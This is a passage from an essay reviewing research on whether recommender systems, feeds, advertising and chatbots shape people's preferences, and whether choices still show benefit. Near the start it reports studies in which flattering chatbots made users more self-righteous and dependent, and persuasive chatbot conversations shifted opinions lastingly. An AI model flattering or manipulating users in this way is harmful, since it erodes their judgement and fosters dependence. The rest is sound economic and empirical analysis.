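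The researchers contacted some participants again a month later and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained. This is unusually good evidence that a single conversation can have a lasting effect. However, the study measured opinions rather than preferences, and its participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot.

Evidence about flattery may bear more directly on whether AI assistants change what people want. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. When the chatbot took their side, people became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. So the flattering answers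 changed what people wanted to do about a friend or relative, at least for the moment. A single conversation can't show whether people come to need more agreement as they get used to it.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants a text or voice chatbot and what to discuss with it, but participants chose how much to use it. Those who used it more reported greater loneliness and emotional dependence, though lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Dependence on a chatbot also differs from a taste for it, since a person can rely on one while wishing she preferred other company.

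### Preferences that change without any influence

Some changes in preference that look like the result of influence would have happened anyway. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who were asked which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order. Although nobody tried to change their minds, people changed their answer to the same comparison about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, most often when the choice was hard.

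Carelessness does not explain all of these changes. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models matched less closely the further apart the sessions were. Some people had begun to consider fewer facts about the patients. The figures may not apply to tastes, since choosing which stranger gets a kidney is unlike choosing music, but researchers who study tastes face the same problem.

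Suppose 100 people say whether they prefer jazz or pop, then use a music service for two weeks. When asked again, 12 give a different answer. If 10 out of 100 similar people also change their answer without using the service, the service may account for only two of the 12, and a difference that small could be chance. A before-and-after comparison without a control group, such as Liang and Willemsen's comparison of most-played tracks, cannot separate the service's influence from changes that would have happened anyway.

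### Why the results differ, and how large the effects are

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from participants' earlier exposure. Most participants in a feed experiment have already used the feed for years, so taking it away for a few weeks tests whether its earlier influence wears off, not whether it ever occurred. The jazz listener might go on playing pop for months after leaving her music service, and an experiment that only removed the service would then miss its effect on her taste.

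Changing one person's feed also differs from changing everybody's. An experiment that randomises individuals changes their feeds but not the world around them. A person with a chronological feed still talks to friends who use the algorithm, and still reads posts that people wrote with the algorithm in mind. If an algorithm changes which songs musicians record, people with and without the algorithm both hear those songs, so comparing the two groups won't measure that effect.

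The Music Lab experiment showed that different songs could become hits by dividing participants into eight separate worlds, each with its own download counts. Comparing people within one world would not have shown this, because they all saw the same counts. Researchers can't easily run this kind of experiment on whole countries, so the society-wide effects of feeds remain largely unmeasured.

Party loyalty did not change on Meta's platforms or X, but views on current events did change on X. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisanship is more rigid than such views over short periods. These political results don't show whether tastes are similarly rigid, or easier to change than opinions because people have less reason to defend them.

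With those limits, the size of the measured effects is fairly clear. Showing people a predicted rating can move their own rating by half a standard deviation or more within minutes. Using a different feed for weeks moves political attitudes by around a tenth of a standard deviation or has no detectable effect. A small average effect could still hide large changes in a few people. Gauthier and colleagues' sample was too small to test reliably who changed most, although the shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents.

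It is less clear how long these changes last. The effect of podcast recommendations faded within weeks, as did much of the new openness to electronic music. More than a third of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month. The experiments on listening and viewing give no good evidence that a recommender has replaced one lasting taste with another, but they would probably have missed a change that builds up slowly over several years.

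### What simulations can add

Since long experiments on real platforms are difficult, many researchers simulate them. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts with five years of Amazon purchases by 2,191 people. Its simulated shoppers sometimes take an item from the recommender's list, and otherwise choose from a set made up of 40 per cent generally popular items, 40 per cent items they have bought before and 20 per cent items new to them. The recommender then learns from what they bought, and the cycle repeats.

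Individual shoppers' purchases became more varied in this simulation, while demand as a whole became concentrated on fewer products. In the Spotify experiment both results were reversed. Individual listeners chose podcasts from a narrower range of categories and became less like one another. Recommendations may affect shopping and podcast listening differently, but the simulated result also depends on the researchers' assumptions about how people choose. Barlacchi and colleagues cite work showing that a different model of choice can significantly change a simulation's predictions about variety. A follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), repeats the warning that such assumptions may limit how far the results apply to real people.

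The difficulty is sharpest when a simulation is about changing minds. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, a person's opinion is a number between −1 and 1. For someone with no social network who clicks on every recommendation, the opinion at step *k* is

*x*<sub>*k*</sub> = α*x*<sub>0</sub> + β*x*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + (1 − α − β)*u*<sub>*k*−1</sub>.

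Here *x*<sub>0</sub> is her original opinion, *x*<sub>*k*−1</sub> is her opinion one step earlier, and *u*<sub>*k*−1</sub> is the position of the item she clicked on. The constants α and β are the weights on the first two, and the item's position gets the remaining weight.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the opinion of a user who starts at 0 and sees only items at 1 moves to 0.2, then to 0.26, and settles at about 0.29. It moves because the equation gives recommendations a weight of 0.2, and would stay at 0 if that weight were zero. Her opinion also drifts back towards 0 once she stops clicking, but this is an assumption of the model, so the model can't be used to determine whether real changes last.

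Such models help us work out what follows from an assumption. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh use theirs to show that people can limit the drift in their views by clicking less when they notice it. But we need data from real people to learn how large the weight on recommendations is, or whether it is above zero for tastes.

Simulating users with a language model instead of an equation does not remove the problem. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 users simulated by a language model saw only action and horror films, and after more than 20 pages they tended to rate those genres higher. Psychologists have described a similar effect of repeated exposure in people, and a model trained on human writing may have learned the pattern from that writing. The researchers say the result needs further validation.

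### Do feeds make people more predictable?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a well-known argument that an algorithm trained to maximise clicks can get more of them by changing users so that their choices become easier to predict, as well as by learning what they like. He suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable than others. Russell claims both that the objective rewards changing users and that real feeds have made people more predictable. Experiments that train models on user feedback bear on the first claim.

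The Spotify experiment offers some support for the second part. Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of each person's listening by its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *s*<sub>*c*</sub> ln *s*<sub>*c*</sub>,

where *s*<sub>*c*</sub> is the share of her streams in category *c*. Someone who splits her listening equally between comedy and news scores 0.69, someone who plays comedy nine times out of ten scores 0.33, and someone who plays only comedy scores 0. Among people who played any podcasts, the average was 11.5 per cent lower with personalised recommendations. Other things being equal, narrower listening is easier to predict.

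But the recommendations also drew in people who would not otherwise have played a podcast, so the two groups of listeners were not strictly comparable. Spotify had fixed each person's recommendations before the experiment, so the software was not learning how to change people during it. The narrowing also faded when the experiment ended, which suggests that it came from what people were offered. Recommenders do not always narrow choice. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left the variety of individuals' choices the same or slightly increased it.

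If people's ratings move towards whatever the system predicts, its predictions will look more accurate than they are. The experiments on predicted ratings offer little direct support for this apparent gain in accuracy. When people saw the system's actual prediction for a television show, its errors were spread about as widely as when they saw no prediction, with standard deviations of 0.96 and 0.94 respectively. For jokes, the errors were slightly less spread out when people saw the prediction, at 0.97 against 1.07. These differences are small, and the researchers did not set out to test them.

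The X experiment does not settle the matter either. The algorithm moved some people's views in a conservative direction, but that does not necessarily mean their views became more extreme, and the researchers did not measure whether these people's next clicks became easier to predict.

A system can also get better at predicting someone who has not changed. The music service will predict the jazz listener better after a year because it has a year of her data. It will do even better if it offers her only pop, because there is less to predict. Russell's claim is true of her only if she herself has become more predictable.

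Researchers could test Russell's claim that feeds make people more predictable by randomly assigning new users to a service that maximises engagement or to one that does not. After a year, both groups would choose freely from the same large catalogue, without recommendations. The researchers would then train the same prediction method on equal amounts of data from each group's choices and compare how well it predicted each group's later choices. So far, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis about what feeds could do to people, but the evidence that they have done it is weak and indirect.

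## Choice as the standard of benefit when the product has shaped the choice

Companies often defend a product by pointing out that people choose it, and economists commonly measure its benefit by what buyers will pay. If the product has changed what those people want, this defence becomes circular. The argument has four steps:

1. People choose the product over the alternatives, and its defenders treat this as evidence that it benefits them.
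2. People choose it because they prefer it, so the evidence is only as good as their preferences.
3. The product helped to produce those preferences.
4. Their choice is therefore not independent evidence that the product benefits them.

A product can shape its users' tastes and still do them a great deal of good, but their choosing it is no longer evidence that it does. Similarly, a high mark doesn't show that an exam paper is excellent if the teacher adjusted the marking scheme to fit it, even though the paper may be excellent. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2005) describes the same difficulty for whole economies, which economists have to evaluate "with a measuring rod that itself changes with the system".

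The third premise is a factual claim, and the evidence for it is stronger for grocery brands than for recommender systems. The kind of influence also matters. If the music service only taught the jazz listener something true about pop, her choice of pop is better evidence of what benefits her than her earlier choices were.

### Galbraith and Hayek

The best-known version of the argument is in *The Dependence Effect* (1958), a chapter of the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's book *The Affluent Society*. The chapter attacks the belief that a rich country should keep producing more because its people keep wanting more. Its key sentence is "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants."

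Production can create wants passively, as when one family buys a new car and the neighbours want one, or actively, through advertising and salesmanship. Galbraith called this the dependence effect, because wants come to depend on the process that satisfies them.

Galbraith did not object to wants for being frivolous or strange. If demons attacked a man every morning and gave him a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, Galbraith thought it would make sense to find him those goods. But if the man had raised the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he should get rid of some demons instead of buying more goods.

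Galbraith concluded that we can no longer assume people are better off when production is higher. He also made the bolder claim that any wants advertising can create are not very urgent, pointing out that a hungry man does not need to be told that he needs food.

The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He accepts that people would not want most of what they want if nobody produced it. Our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and we learn the rest by seeing what other people enjoy. But this is as true of music, painting and literature as of breakfast cereal. Nobody felt a need for novels before they existed, and Hayek learned his own taste for Jane Austen. Schools deliberately teach children to like literature, and even employ writers to help. If a want were unimportant because the product that satisfies it also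 created it, literature would be worthless.

Hayek also argues that no single producer can determine what a particular consumer will want. Each producer tries to make people want its goods, but so do its competitors, and consumers also learn from one another. The producers' uncoordinated efforts are one part of the environment that shapes tastes. Hayek concedes that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could determine a particular consumer's wants.

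The later history of General Motors supports Hayek here. In 1967 Galbraith wrote that the company's designs were the fashion in cars rather than a response to it. According to David Henderson's biography of Galbraith for Econlib, the company then had about half the American market, and by 2005 its share had fallen by more than half. Its decline shows that one company could not dictate which car people wanted. But the buyers it lost mostly went on buying cars, so the decline does not show how far the industry as a whole had taught people to want them.

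Hayek's reply shows that a want's origin does not make it unimportant, but not that people gain when a producer creates a want and then satisfies it. In one of Galbraith's own examples, a charitable man raises money for more hospital beds while refusing to notice that the town's doctor is running over pedestrians to keep the beds full. The injured people urgently need beds, so Galbraith was wrong to infer that created wants are not urgent. But the beds do not make them better off than if the doctor had left them alone.

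Literature seems different because most of us believe that learning to love novels makes a person's life richer. That is probably true, but our reason for believing it isn't that novels sell well. Hayek's example persuades us because we judge literature to be valuable independently of the demand for it. Anyone defending another product that creates its own demand also needs a reason to think it valuable that doesn't depend on that demand.

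### The listener's loss and gain

Suppose the music service really did change the jazz listener's taste. She used to play only jazz and now plays only pop. These invented figures show how much each kind of music is worth to her:

| | Jazz | Pop | Effect of moving from jazz to pop |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her old tastes | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| By her new tastes | 5 | 9 | +4 |

The change from jazz to pop is a loss of 6 by her old tastes and a gain of 4 by her new ones. At both times she chose the music she valued more, so neither choice looks like a mistake. The service can truthfully say that she would now lose 4 by going back to jazz, but it doesn't follow that she gained 4 from her year with the service.

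The numbers in the two rows cannot be compared, because each row has its own scale. Those in a row show only how strongly she prefers one option to another while she has those tastes. So we cannot conclude that she has lost 1 because she used to get 10 from her music and now gets 9, or that the loss of 6 outweighs the gain of 4. If we double the numbers in the bottom row, to 10 for jazz and 18 for pop, they describe the same preferences and predict the same choices. Yet she now seems to have gone from 10 to 18, and a gain of 8 seems to outweigh the loss of 6. We cannot work out from her choices which scale is right, since she never makes a choice with both sets of tastes at once.

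Another measure, such as how much she enjoys an ordinary evening, might let us compare the two periods on one scale. But we could not have inferred that enjoyment from what she played.

Sometimes both rows lead to the same verdict, so there is no need to compare them. *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* (Steedman, 2011) describes an economy with two goods in which one group uses some of its goods to persuade the other to pay more for what the first group sells. In the example, the persuaders end up with more of both goods and the others with less of both, so the others are worse off whether we use their old preferences or their new ones. The same would be true of the listener if the service had left her with less jazz and less pop than before. When the verdicts conflict, as they do in the table, Steedman thinks standard welfare economics has no way to combine them.

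### Advertising judged by the tastes it creates

Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, used the same approach to ask whether companies advertise too much. They assumed that advertising changes tastes. They judged the situations before and after the change by the original tastes, and then by the new ones, rather than comparing satisfaction before the change with satisfaction after it.

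The figures in this example are invented, but the reasoning is theirs, as Bagwell explains it in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003). A company with no competitors makes a product for £20 a unit. Without advertising, it can sell *Q* units at a price of 100 − *Q* pounds each. It makes the most profit by charging £60 and selling 40 units, which earns it 40 × £40 = £1,600.

The company considers a campaign that costs £150 and makes people willing to pay £4 more for every unit. With the campaign, its most profitable price would be £62, at which it would sell 42 units. It would earn 42 × £42 = £1,764, or £1,614 after paying for the campaign. That is £14 more than before, so the company goes ahead.

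Judged by the new tastes, the two extra units are worth about £63 each to the people who buy them, or £126 together, and cost £40 in total to make. The benefit is £86, but the campaign cost £150, so buyers and the company together are £64 worse off. Judged by the old tastes, the extra units are worth only about £59 each and the loss is £72, so the campaign is wasteful by both standards even though it is profitable.

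The advertising is profitable because the company can charge £2 more for each of the 40 units it would have sold anyway, which brings in £80. The company counts this as a return on its advertising, but the money came from buyers who got nothing new for it.

The same reasoning applies to how much a company advertises. It will keep spending until the last pound brings in only one more pound. Part of that return comes from charging existing buyers more, so if the company advertised slightly less, its profit would hardly change and its buyers would gain. A company with market power therefore advertises too much, by either set of tastes, if its advertising raises the price. Dixit and Norman found an even stronger case against advertising in markets with several sellers, where, as Bagwell explains, a company can also profit from advertising by taking customers from another.

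This result is strong because it does not require us to decide which tastes are the right ones, but it depends on advertising raising the price. Tremblay and Tremblay (2012), in a textbook chapter also called *Advertising and Welfare*, treat tastes the same way and show that a monopolist whose advertising lowers the price advertises too little. Bagwell finds mixed evidence on whether advertising raises prices in markets with several sellers, so the result probably applies to only some advertising.

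### Is the advertising part of what people buy?

Dixit and Norman's method also leaves out the extra value that the first 40 units have under the new tastes. Each is worth £4 more than it was under the old tastes, or £160 in total. But Dixit and Norman also use the new tastes to judge the situation without the campaign, so the £160 appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

Fisher and McGowan (1979), in a comment on the paper, objected to this. People may value the prestige that advertising gives a product, in which case an advertised watch is better to own. The first 40 buyers then each get something worth £4 more, and we should add the £160. This turns the campaign's loss of £64 into a gain of £96, although prices, sales and profits are the same in both calculations.

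*Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Alston, Chalfant and Piggott, 1997) reports Dixit and Norman's reply that the real issue was "whether advertising is itself an object of preferences" or merely shifts people's preferences between goods. Dixit and Norman suspected that some economists would choose the first view because they disliked the implications of the second.

In another comment, Shapiro (1980) found a problem that arises even if advertising has no value in itself. Dixit and Norman assumed that the units sold before the campaign had already gone to the people who would value them most under the new tastes. This is often false when there are many consumers. If a campaign attracts people who turn out to value the product more than some existing buyers do, it also improves how the product is distributed, and Dixit and Norman left this gain out of their calculation.

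The fullest alternative is Becker and Murphy's *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993). Like Stigler and Becker, they keep tastes fixed. They treat an advertisement as a complement to the product, meaning that having one makes people want more of the other. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Murphy compares the two to films and popcorn. Going to the cinema makes people want popcorn, but nobody would say it has changed their taste in food. Because tastes stay fixed, economists can use their ordinary methods to assess whether there is too much advertising. Becker and Murphy find that there may be too much or too little.

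Becker and Murphy's model doesn't imply that people benefit from advertisements. An advertisement is a good if people would pay to see it and a bad if someone has to pay them to see it. Becker and Murphy think that much television and radio advertising is a bad, and that the programmes compensate people for putting up with it. They point out that divorce and unemployment make people unhappy and often make them drink more. Similarly, an advertisement can sell a product by making people feel anxious, envious or guilty.

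For this reason, Quiggin (2006) argues in *Becker and Murphy on advertising* that their model supports Galbraith in most respects. An advertisement can raise demand for new shoes either by associating them with a basketball star or by making people unhappy with the shoes they have. Quiggin considers billboards the worst case, because passers-by have to look at them and get no programme in return.

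Quiggin seems to be right about this. Someone who drinks after a divorce may be better off with the drink than without it, but it doesn't follow that the divorce and the drink together have done her good. The same is true of an advertisement that makes a person miserable and the product that cheers her up again. Becker and Murphy avoid comparing two sets of tastes, but in their model too, a sale does not show that the buyer is better off than if the company had never advertised.

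### The same crisps, two verdicts

A study of potato crisps in Britain shows how much this dispute matters in practice. *The effects of banning advertising in junk food markets* (Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell, 2016) combines records of what people bought with information about which crisp advertisements they were likely to have seen on television. It estimates that a ban on advertising crisps would reduce the quantity sold by about 10 per cent, or by about 15 per cent if companies did not respond by cutting prices.

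They then calculated the ban's effect on welfare under two assumptions. The first is that advertising distorts people's choices, and that their real tastes are the ones they would act on without it. The second, as in Becker and Murphy's model, is that advertising is part of what people value when they buy crisps.

| Monthly effect of a ban | Advertising distorts choices | Advertising is part of the product |
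|---|---|---|
| Consumers: no advertising | +£15.0 million | −£23.2 million |
| Consumers: lower prices | +£3.7 million | +£3.7 million |
| Companies' profits | −£5.1 million | −£5.1 million |
| Total | +£13.6 million | −£24.6 million |

Both columns use the same purchases and demand estimates. The purchases show fairly well what people would buy after a ban, but not whether they would be better off. The figures also leave out any long-term health effects that buyers do not think about in the shop.

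The loss of £23.2 million also depends on an assumption about whether advertising makes crisps more appealing or makes going without them less appealing, much as Quiggin's shoe advertisement makes people unhappy with their old shoes. The researchers point out that both versions can fit the purchases equally well but give different welfare figures. The estimate of £15.0 million avoids this problem, but only by assuming that people's choices without advertising show what is good for them.

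### What choices can still show

Choices are still good evidence of what people want now. If the listener pays £10 a month for a service that plays pop, she probably prefers having it to having the £10, and a government that closed the service tomorrow would be taking away something she wants. Choices can also show which of two services better satisfies a taste that neither of them created. If new subscribers try both for a week and most keep the one with better sound, the circularity argument gives us little reason to doubt that they prefer better sound.

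People's choices about the influence itself are also useful evidence, and Becker and Murphy's test relies on them. If many users would pay to switch off a feed's recommendations, its designers cannot easily claim that the recommendations are part of what those users enjoy. The test works best with new users, because a service could also give people a taste for recommendations.

Choices can rank outcomes even while tastes are changing, provided that preferences are adaptive, which roughly means that people come to favour what they already have. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, considers a series of changes, each of which a person thinks is an improvement by her tastes at the time. If her preferences are adaptive, the series never leads back to where it began, so we can rank one situation above another if a series of improvements leads from the second to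 the first. This fails when people instead tire of what they have. Someone who wants wide ties whenever he owns narrow ones, and narrow ties whenever he owns wide ones, can keep switching for ever, with each switch an improvement by his tastes at the time.

This does not settle the listener's case. Switching from jazz to pop was no improvement by her old tastes, and switching back would be no improvement by her new ones. The service might have led her to pop through many small steps, starting with jazz that sounded a little like pop, and she might have welcomed every step. Von Weizsäcker's method would then rank pop higher. But if the service chose the steps and each one prepared her to like the next, her approval of them is evidence open to the circularity argument.

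### Evidence from outside the circle

One way to answer the circularity argument is to show that its third premise is false for a particular product. If a randomised experiment finds that people given the music service end up with the same tastes as people without it, the service probably did not produce its users' preference for pop, and their choices regain much of their value as evidence. If the two groups' tastes differ, the experiment confirms the premise but does not show whether the change was good or bad.

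Suppose a music service strengthens its users' liking for pop over jazz. To judge whether the service benefits them, researchers need a measure that does not depend on the taste it created. They could look at things that matter to people whichever music they love, such as sleep, money and time with friends. If people given the service sleep worse and see their friends less than people without it, their stronger liking for pop is a poor defence of the service. If they do just as well, these measures do not show whether loving pop is better for the listener than loving jazz.

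Asking people how much they enjoy their evenings would measure the music's effect on them more directly. Both groups should answer at random moments, on the same scale, and without seeing the service's predicted ratings, which can change the ratings people give. Even so, a year of listening to pop could change what someone means by "very enjoyable". People also want more from music than enjoyment, and the listener may have valued jazz partly because it was demanding. Researchers can also ask her what she thinks of the change before and after it happens, although her later answer may reflect the new taste.

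## When people choose what they do not endorse

People's choices can be a misleading guide to their preferences even where the circularity argument does not apply, because people do not always do what they would endorse on reflection. If the jazz listener was only acting on impulse, she still prefers long recordings, and anyone who inferred her taste from her listening history would get it wrong.

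### One ranking for too many purposes

The economist Amartya Sen criticised revealed preference along these lines in *Rational Fools* (1977). He objected that economists use a single ranking of options to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what ought to be done and her actual choices. He wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006).

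Sen used "sympathy" for cases where a stranger's suffering upsets you, so helping also relieves your own distress. He used "commitment" for cases where you help because you think it right, even if you expect to be worse off. An observer who infers welfare from choices would wrongly conclude that you gained from acting on commitment. Sen wanted a richer description of people that includes how they rank their own preference rankings. The listener might have one ranking that puts pop first and another that puts jazz first, and think the jazz ranking better to live by.

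Harry Frankfurt drew a related distinction between desires in 1971. In his terms, a person's will is the desire that actually moves her to act, and a second-order volition is her wish for a particular desire to be her will. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university web page, describes his example of an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants his desire to abstain to win. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton" addict, who has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which desire moves him. Both men might buy the same amount of the drug on the same days, so no one could tell from their purchases which of them wants help to stop.

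Brown applies this to recommender systems. Suppose someone skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. She may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may have caught her eye even though she thinks it's a waste of time, or she may have watched because she hated it. She may not have been watching, because her spouse had started talking to her. The system records twelve seconds in every case. Brown concludes that recommenders that rely on such signals frustrate their users' second-order desires by design.

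More data would solve part of this problem. A talkative spouse interrupts all kinds of videos, so the interruptions should roughly cancel out over thousands of views. But if one kind of video reliably tempts her to watch against her better judgement, more viewing data will only strengthen the system's inference that she wants it.

### How more viewing can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping the host would take them away. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive system, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective system, which looks ahead. If an item appeals to the impulsive system, the user goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective system decides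 whether to stay.

The average number of items she views, *T*, and her average benefit, *S*, are

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Here *v* is an item's average value to her reflective system while that system still wants more, and *W* is the value of what she could have done with the time instead. After each item, *q* is the chance that her reflective system still wants more, and *p* is the chance that she continues on impulse whether or not it does.

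Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.75. On average she wants to watch four videos, and gains 1 from each. She loses 1 on every extra video she watches on impulse.

| Chance that impulse carries her on (*p*) | Videos watched | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

If *p* rises above 0.8, visiting would leave her worse off, so she stops. A platform that measured only her viewing time would see steady success until she left. Her departure would be a late warning, because her benefit from visiting would already have fallen to zero.

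Better videos can also raise viewing. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises to 0.8, she watches five videos and gains 5. In the table she also watches five when *p* is 0.5, but gains only 3. The platform therefore cannot tell from session length whether its videos have become better or more tempting. Tempting videos are not always bad for her. If *p* is 0.5 but the average value of a video is 2.5, she again gains 5, more than she originally gained when nothing tempted her.

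The platform in this model aims only to benefit its users, but it goes wrong because it treats viewing as a measure of benefit. Removing the profit motive would therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

A user who understands how a recommendation system learns can try to steer it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who wants calm music while she works. She picks the first track, the service plays more, and her impulses determine how long she lets it run. If other music keeps her listening longer, the service gains nothing by recommending calm music as long as she always engages. She has to correct this herself by declining the other music often enough that calm music becomes the better choice for the service.

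### People who pay to be stopped

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a field experiment from 2020 that measured self-control problems from people's behavior. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily limits, which took effect the next day and blocked an app once its time ran out.

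Participants were neither required nor paid to use the limits, but 89 per cent of the group did. Over twelve weeks, the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, compared with the control group. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. Someone who was happy with how much she expected to use her phone would have little reason to pay for a limit on it.

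The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments ended it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group. This is evidence of habit, because using an app less now leads to using it less later. Habit by itself need not be harmful. Stigler and Becker might point out that past use may have taught people to get more out of an app.

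Allcott and colleagues combine these results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 per cent of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The estimate may not apply to everyone, since participants volunteered through Facebook advertisements and the researchers guided them through setting limits.

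People can overuse social media and still benefit from it overall. The researchers put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform gives its users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion in value a year. Paying people to cut their use improved their wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly by helping them concentrate. The limits had no statistically significant effect on wellbeing.

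### Products that people use and wish did not exist

Someone can also regret using a product without any lapse of self-control. Suppose a student's wellbeing is 0 if nobody at her college uses TikTok, −4 if everyone including her uses it, and −10 if everyone else uses it and she misses what they are talking about. If the others use it, she sensibly joins. If each point is worth a dollar, she would want at least $6 to leave on her own but would pay up to $4 for everyone to leave.

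Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked what payment students would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while others stayed. They then asked what payment students would need if the researchers had also asked everyone else taking part at their university to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked how students valued a shutdown for all participants at their university, themselves included. Real money could depend on the answers. The average answers from users were:

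| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving while others stay | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Leaving when others have been asked to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Among the university students surveyed, about 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave the platform. A general dislike of technology does not seem to explain this, because students still placed a high value on map apps when they considered a shutdown for everyone. The shutdown would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but students thought this fairly likely. In the Instagram survey, they put the chance at about 45 per cent.

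However, only 57 per cent of those who started the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent of those who started the Instagram one, chose to take part in the deactivation study. The TikTok results are also puzzling. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it. Some of those who would pay for a shutdown may have wanted a month's break from TikTok rather than its disappearance.

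The imagined student's use of TikTok shows that she prefers using it to being the only one left out, but not whether TikTok has made her better off. A time limit might help someone with a self-control problem, but it could harm this student by leaving her out while her friends keep using it.

### What users say about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

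Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets the algorithm chose were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so more time spent went with slightly higher ratings for tweets in general but lower ratings for political tweets.

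A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), asked about people's values rather than individual posts. It collected the feeds of 715 American X users in late 2024 and used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed, such as caring or tradition. It then measured how closely these matched each user's own values on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from accounts that users followed scored 0.30, so people seem to follow accounts that share their values. The values that the algorithm promoted scored −0.15.

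Replies may help explain the gap. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and for Democrats slightly contradicted their values. People often reply to argue, and in the ranking weights it published in 2023, Twitter gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. But Epstein and colleagues had usable engagement data from only 149 people and did not test whether replies caused the mismatch.

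### Are stated preferences any better?

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements, with good reason. Someone who says in a survey that she wants less outrage and more science may be describing the reader she would like to seem, or giving the answer she thinks the researcher wants. Brown notes that many users ignore the controls platforms already give them. Even sincere people can be mistaken about themselves. *Digital Addiction* (2021), the original paper on the phone experiment, found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems.

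This criticism applies more to the feed surveys than to the experiments with phones and students. A person who sets a limit loses access to an app she will later want to open, and a student who exaggerated her dislike of TikTok risked giving up money. Because their choices had consequences, it is less likely that they were only trying to sound respectable.

It is harder to explain why a person's reflective preferences should take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that these are the person's actual preferences, so their model cannot be evidence that they are. The listener might claim to prefer jazz because her friends admire it, even though she enjoys pop more when she is alone. Her endorsement of jazz deserves more weight if she repeats it over several months and will give something up to act on it.

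Overriding people's behaviour for their own good is also paternalistic. About 42 per cent of participants in the phone experiment did not want to change their phone use, and a compulsory limit would have restricted them too. Allcott and colleagues favour measures that help people carry out their own long-run plans while leaving them free to choose. Limits that people set for themselves do both. But a platform that ranks content by engagement is not neutral either, because it is also acting on a view of what its users want.

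Students can't escape a collective trap, in which each uses TikTok because the others do, by limiting their own use. Removing TikTok from a campus would take it away from the users who value it, but keeping it harms the students who wish it were gone. This conflict is between different people, so asking each of them to reflect would not resolve it.

### Feeds built on what people say they want

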